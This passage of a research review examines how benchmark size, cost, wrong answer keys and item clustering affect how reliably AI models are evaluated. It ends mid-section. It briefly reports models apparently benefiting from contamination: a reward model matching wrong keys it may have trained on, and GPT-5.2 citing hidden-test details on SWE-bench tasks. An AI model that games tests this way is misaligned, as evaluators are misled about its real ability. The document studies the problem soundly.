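Makers pay to build a benchmark once, but everyone who uses it pays to run models on it. Running a model costs about the same on generated questions as on an equal number of crowd-written ones. The running cost becomes a problem when makers use cheap generation to produce a much larger benchmark, because every user then pays for the extra questions.

*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* gives token prices that can be used to estimate the cost of testing a model on the 310,000 WordNet questions. If each question takes 150 tokens to ask and the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, one pass through the test would cost about $53,000 with GPT-5.2 Pro, at $21 per million tokens read and $168 per million written. It would cost about $90 with a small model on the researchers' own computers, at 25 cents per million tokens.

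Even a small test can be expensive to run if each answer takes a lot of work. One run of Claude Opus 5 on the 144 cases in *DRBench Pro* cost $261, so about six such runs cost as much as building the final set. Most people would run an expensive model on a random part of a large test and would get little benefit from the rest.

### Replacing a test

A published test can end up in the training data of later models, which may then memorize the answers. Liu and colleagues cite a finding from the makers of Llama 2 that such contamination affected more than 16% of MMLU, a popular exam-style test. When this happens to a crowd-written test, its makers have to pay for most of the work again.

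*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) repeated SQuAD's original procedure to collect new questions, raising pay to $9.60 an hour to match inflation. At those rates, a new test of 10,000 questions, with five questions per paragraph and two extra answers per question, would cost about $4,500. At the 2022 price of $4 per question, it would cost $40,000. Reusing the existing instructions and software saves the fixed cost of a second test but little else.

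A generated test is much cheaper to replace. Liu and colleagues report that each update of *MMBench-Live* takes one to two hours and costs about $30, so monthly updates would cost about $360 a year. In a manual check, 96.06% of the answers were correct. The $30 presumably excludes this check, because people could not have checked many of the 5,900 questions in that time. Measuring the error rate of each new version would require manually checking a new sample.

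A program can update outdated facts at very little cost by rerunning its queries on Wikidata, as KGQAGen does. But a changed answer may reflect an editor's mistake rather than a correction, so someone should check at least some of the changes. New questions from WordNet don't fully solve the problem of leaked answers, because even if the wording is new, the facts are the same.

### What $10,000 buys

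The table uses the set-up costs from the break-even example and, for expert questions, the average prize in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Checking a crowd-written or generated item means collecting five crowd answers at 40 cents each. The costs cover only building the test, and the item counts include items that fail the check.

| Method | Set-up | Items | Items that people check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts write | $1,000 | 45 | 45 |
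| Crowd writes | $1,000 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| Language model writes from documents, at 4 cents | $5,000 | 10,000 | 2,300 |
| Templates and WordNet | $5,000 | About 86,000 | 2,500 |

The size of the graph limits how many items templates can produce long before money does. The figure of 86,000 is the number of distinct WordNet questions, excluding versions that differ only in their distractors.

The three cheaper methods yield nearly the same number of checked items. Generation also adds thousands of unchecked items, whose value depends on the kind of errors they contain. In Majurski and Matuszek's check, 111 of 120 model-written items had a sound question and answer. If that rate held here, about 750 of the 10,000 generated items would be faulty, and the checkers would see fewer than 200 of the faulty ones.

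If the generator costs more than $5,500 to build, the crowd produces more checked items than the templates do. At $9,000, only 500 of the generated items get checked. But crowd questions may fail more often. *WinoGrande* kept 68% of its questions and CommonsenseQA 75%, which would leave between 1,500 and 1,700 of the 2,250 crowd questions. Workers chose the keyed answer on 91% of the WordNet definition questions, which would leave about 2,280 of the 2,500 generated items. The standards differed, though, and *WinoGrande*'s were unusually strict.

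Collecting five answers for every checked item may also waste money. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared ways to allocate 12,000 labels for training data. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, models scored 58.7% on average after training on 12,000 examples with one label each, and 56.9% with 4,000 examples labelled three times each. Labelling 10,000 examples once, then adding two more labels to each of the 1,000 that looked most suspicious, raised the score to 59.1%. A test needs more reliable labels than training data does, but its makers could similarly save money by starting with one or two answers per item and paying for more only where those disagree with the key.

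## When does a larger, noisier test tell you more than a smaller, cleaner one?

For $10,000, a team can build about 2,250 crowd-written items that people have checked, or 10,000 model-written items that are mostly unchecked. The larger set is often better for ranking models, because chance affects its results less. It may be worse for measuring how accurate a single model is, since extra items don't correct errors in the answer key. It can also mislead badly if those errors favour one model.

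### How much chance affects a score

A model's score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. Suppose a model would answer a share *a* of that larger set correctly. The typical size of the chance error in its score on *n* items, called the standard error, is

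standard error = √(*a*(1 − *a*) / *n*)

At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 items and 0.13 points with 100,000. Scores usually fall within two standard errors of the true value, so the smaller test gives the model's accuracy to within about 2.5 points and the larger one to within about 0.25. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so a test needs 100 times as many items to cut it tenfold.

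Sampling error is often the largest source of uncertainty, but it isn't the only one. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance in an experiment with MMLU to the choice of items, so adding items was the best first use of a budget. Once the experiment had used all the available items, a plan that could only add items stopped improving, while one that also varied the wording of the prompt could still improve.

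### What wrong keys do to a score

Suppose that a share *e* of the answer keys are wrong, and that the model's answer matches a wrong key with probability *g*. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − *e*)*a* + *eg*

The measured accuracy is too low by *e*(*a* − *g*), regardless of how many items the test has.

This accounts for the drop from 80 to about 76 points in the earlier example of a five-option test with 5% wrong keys. The model can match a wrong key only by making the same mistake. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the four wrong options, it matches 5% of the wrong keys (a quarter of its 20% error rate), so its measured accuracy is 76.25%. Chance can hide some of this gap with 1,000 items, but with 100,000 the score will be very close to 76.25%, and anyone who looks only at the standard error will be confident in a score that is almost 4 points too low.

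A clean test needs few items to be more accurate than a larger, noisier one. The last column below gives the number of items at which a clean test's standard error equals the gap caused by the noisy test's wrong answer keys.

| Share of wrong keys | Gap from the true 80% | Clean items with an equally large typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 points | 2,840 |
| 5% | 3.75 points | 114 |
| 10% | 7.5 points | 28 |

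So a clean test of 120 items estimates this model's accuracy better than a test of any size with 5% wrong answers in its key, unless the test's makers know enough about those errors to correct the score.

### Comparing two models

Wrong keys do less damage to a comparison between two models. Subtracting one model's measured accuracy from the other's gives

measured lead = (1 − *e*) × true lead + *e* × (difference in *g*)

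If both models match wrong keys equally often, the last term disappears. The better model still comes out ahead on average, but its lead is smaller and so harder to tell apart from luck.

Telling apart models with similar scores takes many items. Miller recommends comparing two models item by item, because this largely cancels out differences in difficulty between questions. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, a test needs about 969 independent items to detect a 3-point lead 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when the models are equal. Detecting a lead one-third as large takes nine times as many items, so a 1-point lead requires about 8,700.

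Many leaderboards fall short of this. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examines 14 benchmarks and finds that on 12 of them, several leading models are too close together to name a winner. On one benchmark, either of the top two models could plausibly have ranked anywhere from first to sixth. The winner's score was also too high by more than a point on seven benchmarks, because the model with the highest score has usually had some luck.

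### One label or several?

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, ask how to use a fixed budget of imperfect labels to pick the better of two models. They consider binary questions, such as whether a comment is toxic, where each label is correct with a probability *q* above 50%. A team can collect one label per item, or collect three labels per item for a third as many items and take the majority vote.

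Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better model. The proof does not cover small budgets, but they also checked almost five billion combinations of settings, some with only a few items, and found no convincing exception under their assumptions.

For example, suppose that one model is right 85% of the time and the other 80%, that their mistakes are independent, and that both answer 1,000 items.

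| | All keys correct | 10% of keys wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the better model gets the point | 170 | 165 |
| Only the worse model gets the point | 120 | 125 |
| Items on which the models differ | 290 | 290 |
| Lead of the better model | 50 | 40 |

When two models disagree on a binary item, exactly one of them gets the point. A wrong key gives the point to the wrong model but does not change the number of disagreements. If a fraction *q* of the keys is correct, the expected lead shrinks to (2*q* − 1) times the true lead, or 0.8 × 50 = 40 items. The chance variation in the lead depends on the 290 disagreements, so it stays at about 17 items.

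When labels are 90% accurate, a model's measured lead is 0.8 times as large as it would be with perfect labels, so the test needs 1/0.8², or about 1.56, times as many items to make up for it. In general, the factor is 1/(2*q* − 1)², where *q* is the label accuracy. Adding 56% more items is much cheaper than tripling the number of labels.

The same arithmetic applies to majority votes. The majority of three labels, each 90% accurate, is right 97.2% of the time. The table shows roughly how many labels it takes to rank two close models as reliably as 1,000 items with perfect answer keys would.

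| Accuracy of each label | One label per item | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,560 | 3,370 | 5,180 |
| 80% | 2,780 | 4,780 | 6,400 |
| 70% | 6,250 | 9,300 | 11,000 |
| 60% | 25,000 | 34,200 | 37,500 |

A vote of three can increase the expected lead by at most half, which is worth 2.25 times as many items, but it needs three times as many labels. Dorner and Hardt suggest that a more flexible scheme might compete, in which a third worker labels an item only if the first two disagree. At 90% accuracy, that would take an average of 2.18 labels per item, or about 2,450 labels in total. That is fewer than the 3,370 needed with three labels for every item, but more than the 1,560 needed with one.

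Similarly, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that studies with one human rating per document ranked translation systems more consistently than studies with two ratings per document and half as many documents.

The answer depends on what the test scores, though. Some tests measure how closely a model reproduces people's ratings when people disagree, for example about how offensive a comment is. In simulations, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that more ratings per item are better if the score is the average distance from people's ratings, while more items are better if the score is how often each model comes closer to those ratings. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the best design for two distance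 scores, given 1,000 ratings in total, had 40 or 100 ratings per item, depending on the resampling method, and so only 25 or 10 items. This choice matters much less for questions with one correct answer, such as where Marie Curie was born, because a second rating only serves to check the first.

### Wrong keys in multiple-choice tests

An error in the answer key usually does less harm in a multiple-choice test than in a binary one. If the key marks the wrong one of five options as correct, two good models will probably both miss the item, so it won't help separate them.

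If every item with a wrong key works this way, a test of *n* items is as informative as one with (1 − *e*)*n* clean items, and its makers need 1/(1 − *e*) times as many items to compensate. With 10% wrong keys, the factor is 1.11 instead of 1.56. In the example above, the lead falls from 50 to 45, but the number of disagreements also falls, from 290 to 261, which removes some of the chance variation around the lead.

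That is a best case, because models sometimes match a wrong key by making the same mistake, and the worse model has more chances to do so because it makes more mistakes. If both models' mistakes are spread evenly over the four wrong options, the factor in this example rises to about 1.2.

Even so, a much larger test gains more from its size than it loses to random errors. The crowd disagreed with 9% of the keys for the WordNet definition questions. If all those keys were wrong and those items did nothing to distinguish models, the test would need only 10% more items to compensate. The $10,000 example is similar. If 7.5% of the 10,000 model-written items are faulty at random, the set is as informative as about 9,250 clean items, enough to detect a lead of 1 point under Miller's assumptions. The 2,250 checked crowd items can only detect a lead of about 2 points or more, even if none of them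 is faulty.

### When one label is not enough

Dorner and Hardt recommend one label per item only if unlabelled items cost little, as with comments or pictures that a team can collect almost for free. In a crowd-written test, somebody has to write each question, which often costs more than labelling it.

Each two-option question in *WinoGrande* cost 20 cents to write, and each check cost 3 cents. If a check is 90% accurate and the writer's own answer does not count, a dollar buys 4.3 questions with one check each, which are as useful for ranking close models as about 2.8 perfectly labeled ones. With three checks each, a dollar buys only 3.4 questions, but they are worth about 3.1 perfectly labeled ones. This advantage is small, and adding a fourth and fifth check would erase it. At this accuracy, three checks become a better choice than one when a question costs at least about four times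 as much to write as to check once.

Dorner and Hardt also make exceptions for teams that need a model's exact accuracy instead of a ranking, for the reason given above, and for tests in which the errors favour the worse model. They leave open whether the theorem holds for items with more than two answers.

Adding noisy items can make a clean test worse. Suppose a team has 1,000 binary items with perfect answer keys and adds 1,000 with keys that are 70% accurate. If every item counts equally, the combined test ranks close models about as well as 980 clean items would, because the noise from the new items slightly outweighs the information they add. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of 30 benchmarks and 375 language models, similarly found that dropping the noisiest parts of large collections of tasks made the overall results more reliable, although the noise in that study was not specifically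 from wrong keys.

### Are errors in generated keys random?

The theorem compares ways of spending a crowd budget, so it does not show that a generated test is better than a crowd-written one. Its arithmetic applies to generated answer keys only if their errors behave like the independent errors of many workers. The keys must be right more than half the time, which is rarely in doubt. Their errors must also be unrelated to the mistakes of the models being compared, and one error must not make others more likely, but these two conditions are much less safe to assume.

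A knowledge graph is a single source, so repeating a query repeats any error in the answer. Adding language models as judges helps less than adding independent judges would, because the models share many mistakes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 language models label sentence pairs and other short texts from three inference tasks. Based on their errors against the answer key, the 32 models were worth only about two independent votes.

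### Wrong keys that favour one model

The last term of the formula for the measured lead can make the comparison misleading when one model matches wrong keys more often than the other. That model may have trained on the source of the test and memorised its mistakes. For example, a model that learned from Wikidata that Roku is based in Los Gatos gets a point for repeating this, while a model that knows the company has moved is marked wrong. Outdated keys probably also favour models with older training data.

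Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, gave seven benchmarks to 114 models and looked for items on which stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to disagree with the answer key. Among the 200 most suspicious items that were not merely matters of opinion, a strong language model judged 95% to have a wrong key. They also found one model that agreed with wrong keys unusually often.

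On the benchmarks about choosing the best of several replies, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the wrong answer keys, compared with 38% for other models of its kind. It may have trained on some of the items, or its makers may have tuned it to do well on these benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because the training data are not public. They also found that some errors had passed unchanged from older datasets into newer benchmarks, which gives models more than one chance to learn them.

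Wrong keys can reverse a close ranking if the worse model scores 40 points higher on the items that have them. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong and the better model has a true lead of 1 point. The worse model gains 2 points from the wrong keys (5% of 40), so it appears to lead by about 1 point. The table shows the chance that the better model gets the higher score if the two models differ on 20% of the items.

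| Items | All keys correct | 5% wrong keys that favour the worse model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1% |

When errors in a test favour the worse model enough to rank it first, adding items makes the wrong ranking more certain. A clean test of 100 items would be much better than a biased one of 10,000. Dorner and Hardt note that majority votes can help on a crowd-labelled test, because they correct some of the wrong answer keys that the worse model has learned. On a generated test, somebody has to correct the source or check the items.

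It is hard to say how often this happens. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a more reassuring case, in which models are tested on deciding which WordNet meaning a word has in a sentence. Reviewers corrected the labels of 211 of 363 suspicious items. If OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had memorised the old labels, these corrections should have lowered its score, but it gained 190 items and lost five.

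This is good evidence that GPT-5.5 was not repeating those 211 labels from memory. But a panel of models had picked the items for review, presumably because the models' answers differed from the labels. Wrong labels that all the models had memorised would have been less likely to reach the reviewers.

Faulty questions can also affect a ranking without any memorisation. *BenchMarker* compares ten models on 12 benchmarks, with and without the questions its toolkit flagged for writing errors. Removing those questions moved some models by up to two places, more than removing the same number at random did. Removing questions flagged for contamination or shortcuts left the order unchanged.

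### Questions that come in clusters

The standard error formula assumes that the items are independent, but a model that has not learned a concept tends to miss several items in that concept's semantic cluster.

Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would give the same precision:

effective size = *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

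Here *k* is the number of items in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two items from the same cluster. If ρ is 0, the items are independent. If ρ is 1, the model gets either all or none of a cluster right, and each cluster counts as one item.

WordNetQA has 148,662 definition questions, counting each set of distractors separately, in clusters of about ten. If results within a cluster have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 148,662 / 5.5, or about 27,000. The standard error for a model with 80% accuracy then rises from 0.10 to 0.24 percentage points.

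The 0.5 is an assumption, but Miller's results on three existing tests give some idea of what is realistic. The table gives the ratio of the standard error that allows for clusters to the one that ignores them. The last two columns are rough calculations from these ratios, assuming all clusters in a test are the same size.

| Test | Items | Clusters | Ratio of standard errors | Effective size | Correlation |
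|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | About 1,030 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in ten languages | 1.88 | About 700 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | About 2,900 | 0.09 |

DROP has nearly three times as many items as RACE-H, but is equivalent to only about a third as many independent items as RACE-H. If the correlation within WordNet clusters were the same as within MGSM's, the definition questions would be equivalent to about 42,000 independent items instead of 27,000. The correlation may also be lower when two models are compared, because both may do badly on the same concepts, and this shared difficulty cancels out.

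New versions of existing questions add little precision. The definition set has 31,380 distinct questions about 15,159 concepts. If questions about the same concept have a correlation of 0.5, these give as much precision as about 20,000 independent items, and the other 117,000 versions raise this only to 27,000. Even an unlimited number of versions could not raise it above about 30,000. The benefit is probably smaller still, since versions that differ only in their distractors should be more closely correlated than distinct questions about the same concept. To get more precision, the makers would have to cover more concepts.

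Errors also come in clusters, because a wrong answer key affects every version of its question and a faulty template affects every item built from it. So even errors that favour no model average out more slowly than the same number of independent errors would.

### Models near the ceiling

Wrong answer keys matter most when models rarely make mistakes. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 98% and 99% on a test with 5% wrong keys, and neither matches a wrong key. They score 93.1% and about 94%. The second model makes half as many real mistakes as the first but has only about a seventh fewer items marked wrong. Wrong keys account for five of the second model's roughly six percentage points of apparent error.

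If the wrong keys affect both models equally, a large enough test will still rank them correctly. But the true lead is only 1 point, so a small bias can reverse the order. A model that matches an extra quarter of the wrong keys gains 1.25 points.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, examined 15 benchmarks on which model scores seemed to have reached their limit. They ran several leading models on a sample from each benchmark and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They then removed badly written questions and corrected wrong answer keys. In SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, they removed or corrected 30 of 300 questions. One of these states that there are 14 bags of cookies and then asks how many bags there are, but the answer key is 2.

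On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions or answer keys accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. The rest were real, and some were surprisingly basic. In one question, somebody stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink. Several leading models of January 2025 said "it" was the pen. People who dismissed the last few percent of errors as noise would have missed this. A few hundred carefully checked items can be more useful for finding rare failures than many thousands of unchecked ones.

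Human checking does not always prevent the problem. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a bug in real software. Three experts reviewed each task before the benchmark's release in 2024. The answer key is a set of hidden software tests that a solution must pass to count as correct.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had serious faults. Some of the hidden tests required a particular function name that the task never mentioned, so they rejected working solutions. A model that failed all 82 could score no more than 83.6% on the whole benchmark, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

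The faults also favoured models that had seen the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included the name of a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task did not specify, along with details from the software's release notes. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended that others do the same.

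### Training data is different

The case for single labels is weaker for training data. In a test, random errors in the answer key shrink the better model's apparent lead, but more items can make up for this. In training, a model learns from the labels, and each new example usually helps less than the one before. Once extra examples add little, better labels may help more.

In *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010) tested this by adding random errors to the labels of eight datasets and training decision trees on them. In one experiment, the trees learned to tell edible from poisonous mushrooms. With 100 examples and 60% accurate labels, buying more labels for the same examples was better than buying new examples. With 50 examples and 80% accurate labels, buying new examples was better, because the original 50 soon had nearly perfect labels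 but were too few to learn from.

Whether it was better to label more examples or to label each one several times also depended on cost. When each new example cost three times as much as a label and labels were 60% accurate, taking a majority vote of five labels per example did at least as well as using single labels on all eight datasets. The type of model and the size of the budget can also change which option is better.

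For modern language models with more ordinary labels, the evidence again favours quantity. Chen and colleagues compared ways to spend their 12,000 labels, and majority voting gave the worst results on all four tasks, with three models of very different sizes.

Their targeted relabelling did better, but choosing which labels to check is difficult. Ipeirotis and colleagues found that relabelling the examples on which workers disagree most was worse in the long run than giving every example the same number of labels. Most of the budget went to a few examples that kept getting mixed labels, and examples on which the first workers had agreed on the wrong answer were never relabelled. With two possible answers and labels that are 60% accurate, three workers who agree are wrong 23% of the time.

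## What control over meaning does automatic generation give?

Automatic generation lets a test's makers change one property of a question and keep the rest the same. In the trousers item, they could replace the distractors "bell-bottoms" and "kilt" with "parliament" and "volcano" and leave the sentence, the question and the correct answer unchanged. If a model gets the easy version right and the original wrong, the close distractors are probably the reason.

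### Why crowds are hard to control

A crowd worker asked for a question that takes exactly four hops has no graph in which to count them, and to most people "trousers are a commodity" is a single step. Another worker, asked for a one-hop question, will probably pick a different subject and different words, so the two questions will differ in many ways besides the number of hops. Richardson and Sabharwal add that real exam questions have a similar problem, because one question often tests several skills.

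Crowd workers can write examples with simple controls, such as the paired sentences in *WinoGrande*, but would find it much harder to write the same question at five levels of difficulty.

Researchers sometimes try to cover a range of hop counts by combining existing tests, and *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) shows why this can fail. Its 82 questions with one or two hops all come from LC-QuAD 2.0, and its 43 questions with more hops all come from QALD. When models received the relevant facts from the graph, they scored 0.71 on LC-QuAD and 0.27 on QALD. Without those facts, they scored 0.23 on LC-QuAD and 0.43 on QALD. Because the ranking reverses, the two sets evidently differ in more than hop count, and nobody can tell how much of either gap is due to hops.

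### Number of hops

Richardson and Sabharwal's best model was based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, so their results are dated. They first tested it without training it on their own questions. On questions about narrower types, with sisters as distractors, its accuracy fell from 47% at one hop to 15% at four. Random guessing would score about 20%, so the close but wrong options misled it at four hops.

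Adding hops to a question also changes its key, though, and a term four links below a concept is likely to be rarer than one directly below it. Some of the fall may therefore come from unfamiliar words. WordNet's links do not show how common a word is, so a program that follows them does not hold word frequency constant.

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) dealt with unfamiliar facts more directly. They built chains of one to six hops from Wikidata, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", which takes two. Before testing a model on a chain from memory, they checked that the model could answer each of the chain's single-hop questions. They also ran tests with the facts in the prompt, using invented names so that the model could not rely on memory and mixing in 16 similar chains as decoys.

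The table gives the results for three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

| Hops | Facts in memory only | Facts in the prompt, with invented names |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37–64% | 100% |
| 3 | Not stated | At least 94% |
| 4 | At most 12% | 81% for Kimi |
| 6 | 2–6% | 4–29% |

The models could recall the individual facts but failed to combine them, which one-hop questions alone could not have shown. When the prompt gave the facts under their real names, accuracy at six hops was 36% to 71%, higher than with either the prompt or recall alone.

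Other models do better on some questions of this kind. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) used templates to produce questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Answering without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% right on two-hop questions and 34% on three-hop questions, compared with about 10% and 4% for the much older GPT-4. At four hops, every model was at or near chance. Gemini's prompts included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave it more room to compute, and without them its scores fell to 46% and 18%.

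Both studies prevented models from writing out their reasoning, which people normally let them do for hard questions. Finding the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, for example, is much easier for a model that can first write down the director's name.

The number of hops in the graph may also differ from the number of steps a model takes. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" without recalling the year, because the name and the country often appear together. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training data. Detkov and colleagues dropped chains in which Wikidata directly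 links two entities that are not neighbours in the chain, and Greenblatt designed the templates so that always guessing the most common answer would score under 5%. A generator controls the number of links exactly, but it takes extra work like this to make a model need them to answer the question.

### Closeness of the distractors

Richardson and Sabharwal's program could pair the same question and correct answer with different sets of wrong answers. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 88% with randomly chosen wrong answers to 64% with wrong answers one WordNet link above or below the concept being tested. The model could often distinguish a word's meaning from unrelated ones but not from neighbouring ones, so the 88% figure alone would have overstated how precisely it captured word meanings.

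Questions with close distractors are still harder in newer work. *CHARM* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that play characters from different cultures, compares the 20% of its questions whose distractors are most similar in meaning to the answer with the 20% whose distractors are least similar. Models did consistently worse on the first group. This is weaker evidence than a comparison between two versions of the same question, because the first group may also be harder for other reasons.

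RoBERTa's fall from 88% to 64% may also be partly because some of the closest distractors could be correct answers.

### Every fact about a concept

A model that has learned what trousers are should be able to answer several questions about them. After training models on up to 3,000 of the generated questions, Richardson and Sabharwal therefore also scored whole semantic clusters, giving credit only if a model answered every question in the cluster correctly. RoBERTa's score was 14 to 44 points lower on this measure.

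The last column below is a rough calculation of how many clusters RoBERTa would have passed if its mistakes had been spread at random. It assumes that every cluster has the average size for its set.

| Subject of the questions | Single items correct | Whole clusters correct | Expected if mistakes were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 89% | 75% | 31% |
| Synonyms | 81% | 62% | 29% |
| Broader types | 78% | 54% | 28% |
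| Narrower types | 81% | 37% | 10% |

RoBERTa passed far more clusters than it would have if its mistakes had been spread at random, so the mistakes were concentrated in certain clusters. For definitions, all of its mistakes fell on a quarter of the concepts. For narrower types, it made at least one mistake on nearly two thirds of the concepts, though these clusters are also the hardest to pass because they are the largest, with 11 items on average.

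Passing a cluster does not prove that a model understands the concept. A model given only the answer options passed 35% of the clusters about broader types, because the clues in those options often repeat across a cluster.

Cluster scoring also magnifies noise. Suppose that each item has a chance *e* of being faulty, that faults are independent, and that a flawless model misses every faulty item. Its chance of passing a cluster of *k* items is

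chance of passing = (1 − *e*)^*k*

| Faulty items | Cluster of 5 | Cluster of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% |
| 9% | 62% | 39% |

With 3% of items faulty, a flawless model would score 97% on single items but pass only about 74% of ten-item clusters.

Richardson and Sabharwal's results give some indication of how much noise there was. RoBERTa passed 75% of the definition clusters, which have about ten items each. If faults were independent and always made a model lose a point, no model could pass that many clusters if much more than 3% of the items were faulty. Crowd workers disagreed with 9% of the answer keys, so either most of those keys were correct or the faults were concentrated in the same clusters.

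Faults are very likely to be somewhat concentrated in the same clusters, because a typical definition cluster has only about two distinct questions and the versions of each share one key. If 3% of the distinct questions had wrong keys and nothing else was faulty, a flawless model would still pass about 94% of the clusters. A distractor that is actually true may affect only one version of a question, so this kind of fault lowers cluster scores the most.

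A more lenient rule, allowing a model to miss one item in ten, would help. A flawless model would then pass about 97% of clusters, even with independent errors in 3% of the items. However, a model with one real gap in its knowledge would also pass.

### How well known the subject is

Wikidata covers both famous and obscure subjects, and Wikipedia page views roughly measure how well known each one is. Li used page views to pick subjects for most of the harder Wikidata questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, but six reference models determined the final tiers. A question went into the tier of the weakest model that could answer it, and Li dropped about 15% of the questions because a weaker model got them right and a stronger one got them wrong.

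The last column shows how much accuracy rises in each tier when a model is ten times as large, based on 93 open models.

| Tier | Weakest reference model that answers correctly | Gain from tenfold size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 7 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 14 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 28 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 30 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 22 points |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 points |
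| 7 | None | 2 points |

Each tier is useful for comparing models of a certain size. Nearly every model can answer the tier 1 questions, so they are of little use for comparing large models. Tier 6 separates some of the strongest models, with GPT-5.5 scoring 67% and GPT-5 scoring 44%. A test made only of famous subjects would not have shown most of that difference.

Li also found that newer open models scored barely higher on factual knowledge than older ones of the same size. The gain was 0.13 percentage points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. On reasoning tests, small models keep catching up with larger, older ones. If factual knowledge had followed that trend, the gain would have been about 1.3 points a month. Li concludes that models can learn to reason with fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, but still need enough of them to store facts.

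However, the tiers differ in the type of question as well as in the fame of the subject. Language models wrote about four fifths of the questions in tiers 1 and 2, whereas tier 7 is half Wikidata questions and half questions about computer scientists. FACT-BENCH separates question type from fame better, because it draws both well-known and obscure subjects from each of its 20 fields.

A low score can also mean that a model declined to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62% overall and Opus 4.6 scored 74%. Li attributes the difference mainly to the newer model refusing more often. The scoring gives no credit for "I don't know", so a refusal lowers the score as much as a wrong answer.

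### Number of correct answers

Most tests avoid questions with several correct answers, but Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) produced them deliberately in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*. Their benchmark, MACE, has 12,000 questions, split equally among those with one, two, four and six correct answers. Most come from Wikidata, and the rest are about mathematics. One template asks for a person who received a certain award between two years, so changing the years changes the number of correct answers.

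The researchers wanted to know whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A common way to measure confidence is to ask the model the same question many times and see how often its answers agree. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Correct answers | Accuracy | Confidence from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 51% |
| 2 | 55% | 49% |
| 4 | 60% | 40% |
| 6 | 62% | 36% |

When questions had more correct answers, the model was right more often but its measured confidence was lower. Asked for an over-the-counter headache drug, a model may sometimes answer "acetaminophen" and sometimes "ibuprofen", and the method treats this variation as doubt even though both answers are right. Between questions with one correct answer and those with six, confidence fell by 15 points for the 70B Llama model and 6 points for the 8B version, probably because the larger model could produce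 more of the right answers and switched between them.

Wang and colleagues suggest adding up the probabilities of all the answers a model gives, instead of looking for agreement. With all four kinds of question mixed together, this raised the chance that a correct answer had a higher confidence score than an incorrect one only slightly, from 75.3% to 76.7%. The discovery of the problem seems more important than this fix.

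The reason accuracy rose is less clear. A wider range of years contains more winners, but it is also more likely to contain a famous one. Wang and colleagues consider the questions comparable in difficulty because they share templates and types of fact, but famous winners could still explain the rise.

MACE was also much less automatic than WordNetQA. After filters had removed 92% of the raw data, ten experts checked what was left, corrected incomplete entries and removed another 19% of the subjects. This was probably necessary, because if a list were missing one winner, a right answer could be marked wrong and the question would be put in the wrong group.

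### Logical relations between questions

A graph also shows how the answers to different questions should fit together. In ProbCT, Richardson and colleagues tested whether models' answers did, using models with up to 14 billion parameters that had been trained to predict text but not to act as chatbots. The table shows how often four of them followed each logical rule better than chance.

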